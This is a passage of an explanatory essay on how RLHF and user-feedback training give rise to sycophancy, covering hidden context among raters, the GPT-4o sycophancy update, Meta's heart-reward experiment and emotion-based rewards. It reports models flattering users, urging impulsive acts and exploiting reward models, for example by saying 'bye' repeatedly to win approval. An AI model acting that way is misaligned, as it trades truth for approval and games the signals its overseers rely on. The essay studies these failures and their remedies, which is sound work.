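If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. The paper suggests that ratings could be this correlated among people who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, but nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF.

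Training can then enlarge a small shared bias. Suppose a bias moves raters from an even split to 53–47 in favour of answer B. The reward model gives B a lead of about 0.12. With λ at 0.1, as before, that lead makes B 3.3 times as likely as A, so the trained model gives answer B about 77% of the time. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of its size in any real system.

### Whose opinion the average reflects

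Raters also disagree because their circumstances differ, and a reward model without information about those circumstances has to merge their opinions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*. It includes who the rater is, which instructions they followed, and even the day of the week. One person's mood is hidden context too, so the robot that learned a false rule about vacuuming had the same problem with a single teacher.

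In their main example, a chatbot advises school students in the United States on applying to college. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families to pay. Suppose, with invented values, that 80% of the raters are well off and find this information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. Other content is worth 0 to everybody. The average value of mentioning the grant is

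0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2,

so the chatbot should mention it if the aim is the greatest average benefit. But in 80% of comparisons the rater prefers the other content. The reward model therefore scores the grant information lower, and training makes the chatbot leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

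This matters because many norms protect a few people from something that suits everyone else. Most raters may like a chatbot that helps them read a neighbour's letter. The few who have had their own letters read may object strongly, but they will be outvoted. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous, since a small group could then dictate the result. They also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone when the context is hidden.

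Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of independent random noise to every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average value. In the grant example, that ranking fails because income affects opinions of one answer far more than the other.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose five raters rank a frank answer, a gentle answer and a refusal, with two points for each first place and one for each second place. Three rank them frank, gentle, refusal, and two rank them gentle, frank, refusal. The frank answer wins by 8 points to 7. If those two falsely rank the refusal second and the frank answer last, the frank answer drops to 6 points and the gentle one wins. Ana has nobody to outvote, so she has no such reason to lie.

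Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to detect hidden context by giving each answer a range of possible scores. They tested them on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models did so on 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom of its range, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Answers that were helpful but harmful had a wide range of scores, so they did badly under this rule. In the ordinary model, helpfulness had made up for harm, much as a robot with a finite penalty for opening letters will open one if the bill inside is valuable enough.

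### Why a less reliable teacher can be more useful

If a system has several teachers, it can choose whom to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues describe each teacher by a number β. The teacher picks the better of two options with probability sigmoid(β × the difference in value), so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Before each question, the system calculates which teacher's answer should improve its estimate the most.

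A less reliable teacher is often the better choice. A teacher who never errs always says that opening the letter is worse than leaving a drawer open, whether the difference in value is 0.2 or 3. A teacher with β = 1 says so 55% of the time if the difference is 0.2 and 95% of the time if it is 3. The learner can therefore use how often this teacher errs to estimate how much worse opening the letter is. In the experiments, choosing teachers by this calculation worked better than always asking the most reliable one.

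The method assumes that the system knows each teacher's β in advance and that all the teachers share the same values. It treats their errors as random, so it can't correct for a bias they share, such as when they all prefer answers that agree with them.

### How much people prefer agreement

*Sycophancy* means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. Answer B is an example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. For a few years, the usual explanation was that RLHF teaches flattery because raters like it.

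Later measurements complicate this explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user's claims, and checked its grades against people's. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

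| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more, minus less |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining they were the user | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using an open website | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points |

Some agreement is deserved, and raters often preferred it most when the user was right. When users made unfounded moral claims or claims about other people, the preference for agreement was +23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena dataset and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So a rating scheme doesn't necessarily pick up a taste for flattery. That depends on who the raters are, what they read and what the developers ask them.

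If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with them should be preferred, but a reward model may learn the broader rule that agreement is good. It would then also favor answers that agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

Results also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a common measure, the share of trials in which a model abandons its first answer when the user pushes back. A model that changes 30 answers out of 100 has a rate of 30%, even if 20 of those first answers were wrong and the user was right to object. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid counting such justified changes by treating agreement as a failure only where the user's claim needed correction.

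### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Raters in ordinary RLHF usually judge someone else's conversation. A company can instead use its own users' reactions, which are closer to Ana's smiles and frowns because users react to answers they wanted for themselves.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

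OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

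This is the company's own early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show that users' approval can mislead a developer both in training and in testing. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI counted this in the model's favour, although the model had partly learned to win approval.

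### Hearts and farewells

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), comparing three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to users' reactions. The reactions were hearts, which people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

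They trained a reward model on a million messages, with extra examples of hearts so that these made up 10% of the total. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although the user may not have bothered to react. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward model, based on expert annotators' choices, and a safety reward model. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

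| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. The model also became more cheerful and less helpful by the expert annotators' standard. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting as if the conversation were already over. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" repeatedly when the user typed gibberish.

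The farewells result from a failure of credit assignment. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model credited the goodbye with approval meant for the whole conversation. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, which rarely get hearts from users, and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Ana's robot would make the same mistake if she always thanked it last thing at night and it concluded that she liked being sent to bed.

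The reward model's high correlation with real hearts did not reveal this. The model predicted how people would react to chatbots that had not been trained on hearts, and training then produced a chatbot that exploited the model's errors. Han and colleagues suggest requiring a high helpfulness score before hearts count, so that cheerfulness can't compensate for a useless answer.

### Rewarding a user's feelings

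Ana's robot had to separate her mood from her judgement. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead made the user's mood the goal. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to talk with users simulated by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after every reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

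The best version raised its average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. Its scores on tests of other skills changed little, going from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics, from 26.7 to 28.0 in programming and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions. In conversation, it offered much more praise and empathy but still rarely gave advice.

Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. That may be right for someone who needs comfort, and they found that although the best version gave little advice, its advice became more welcome. But the reward measures how the user feels when the conversation ends. A user who wants to open the neighbour's letter may feel better after being told yes, and the tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions don't measure whether the model would say no.

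Wang and colleagues call the emotion rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change through fixed reasoning steps. These steps make the score easier to inspect, but the score is still one language model's estimate of how a person would feel. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the test, so part of the improvement may reflect skill at raising that simulator's scores.

Wang and colleagues tried stricter simulated users, who revealed less about their feelings and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. With these users, the best version reached only 66.4, and it also did worse when tested on the stricter users themselves. The researchers suggest that reserved users gave the model too little feedback to learn from. A teacher who rarely approves may likewise be harder to flatter, but the learner may not find out what she wants.

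### Modelling one user at a time

One remedy for hidden context is to give the reward model information about who is asking. It can then score the same answer high for one person and low for another, so the chatbot could mention the Pell Grant to the students who need it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues showing that models trained to keep individual annotators' views separate could do better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority view. They also cite "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues that preserves dissenting opinions. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o update, noting that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

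Many assistants use a simpler method and put a description of the user, or earlier conversations, before each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models with and without information about that user.

A one-paragraph profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of undeserved agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. A long conversation with a fictional user also raised the rate, by about 2 points, even when it came from a different fictional user. A long series of questions about science and programming lowered the rate slightly.

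The users were invented and the messages were meant to provoke agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. They do go further than OpenAI's account, which mentioned cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a general effect.

A personal model brings back the difficulty of learning from one teacher. It should learn that Ana hates torn envelopes, because that is her own affair, but it shouldn't help her read her neighbour's post just because she enjoys hearing about it. Williams and colleagues also expected this kind of model to make manipulation worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a question calls for correction, but the system must first recognise such questions.

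### Whether principles and experts solve the problem

A developer could reply that serious systems don't depend on momentary approval alone, because they also learn from written principles and from trained raters, who can mark down a pleasing answer that is wrong. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's main reward signal apparently restrained sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence. In Meta's experiment, the reward model based on expert choices showed a loss of helpfulness while hearts increased.

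But OpenAI already had principles and experts when it released the GPT-4o update. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update because users who tried it had responded well. Afterwards, it promised to add such tests and to let experts' doubts block a release even when users respond well.

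Principles can also reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used a second language model as the judge to train two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for each of 20 values. One version was trained with instructions that favoured the value and the other with instructions that favoured its opposite.

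In all 20 pairs, the version that favoured the value wrongly agreed with users more often. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, and the largest gap, for supportiveness, was 6 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause this, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of vague, kindly principles, but it doesn't show that written principles usually increase sycophancy.

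*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that prohibitions are safer than preferences. It says that asking which answer is better will always reward agreement to some extent, because agreement is correlated with perceived quality, and that more data can't remove this link. A rule such as "do not help anyone read other people's letters" doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. But the near-zero figure for Community Alignment suggests that the link can be weak if developers choose the raters and questions well. The argument also leaves open where the prohibitions come from. If raters supply them, the raters can overlook the same wrongs they overlook when comparing answers.

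Other remedies change the model or its training directly:

- *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a limit that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stance. Among the models that respect the limit, it selects the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Any sycophancy that the model had before training can remain.
- *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) adjusts only the small set of internal units most closely linked to sycophancy. In two versions of the Gemma 2 model, this reduced sycophantic answers on four datasets and needed very little data.
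- Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found in six models that simply telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and could backfire. Asking it to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence.

For the neighbour's letter, the model would compare its answers to "He won't mind if I open it, will he?" and "I suppose I'd better not open it?" If the first answer is to open the letter and the second is not to, the model is following the user's wishes. If both answers are to open it, the model passes the test but is still wrong about the letter.
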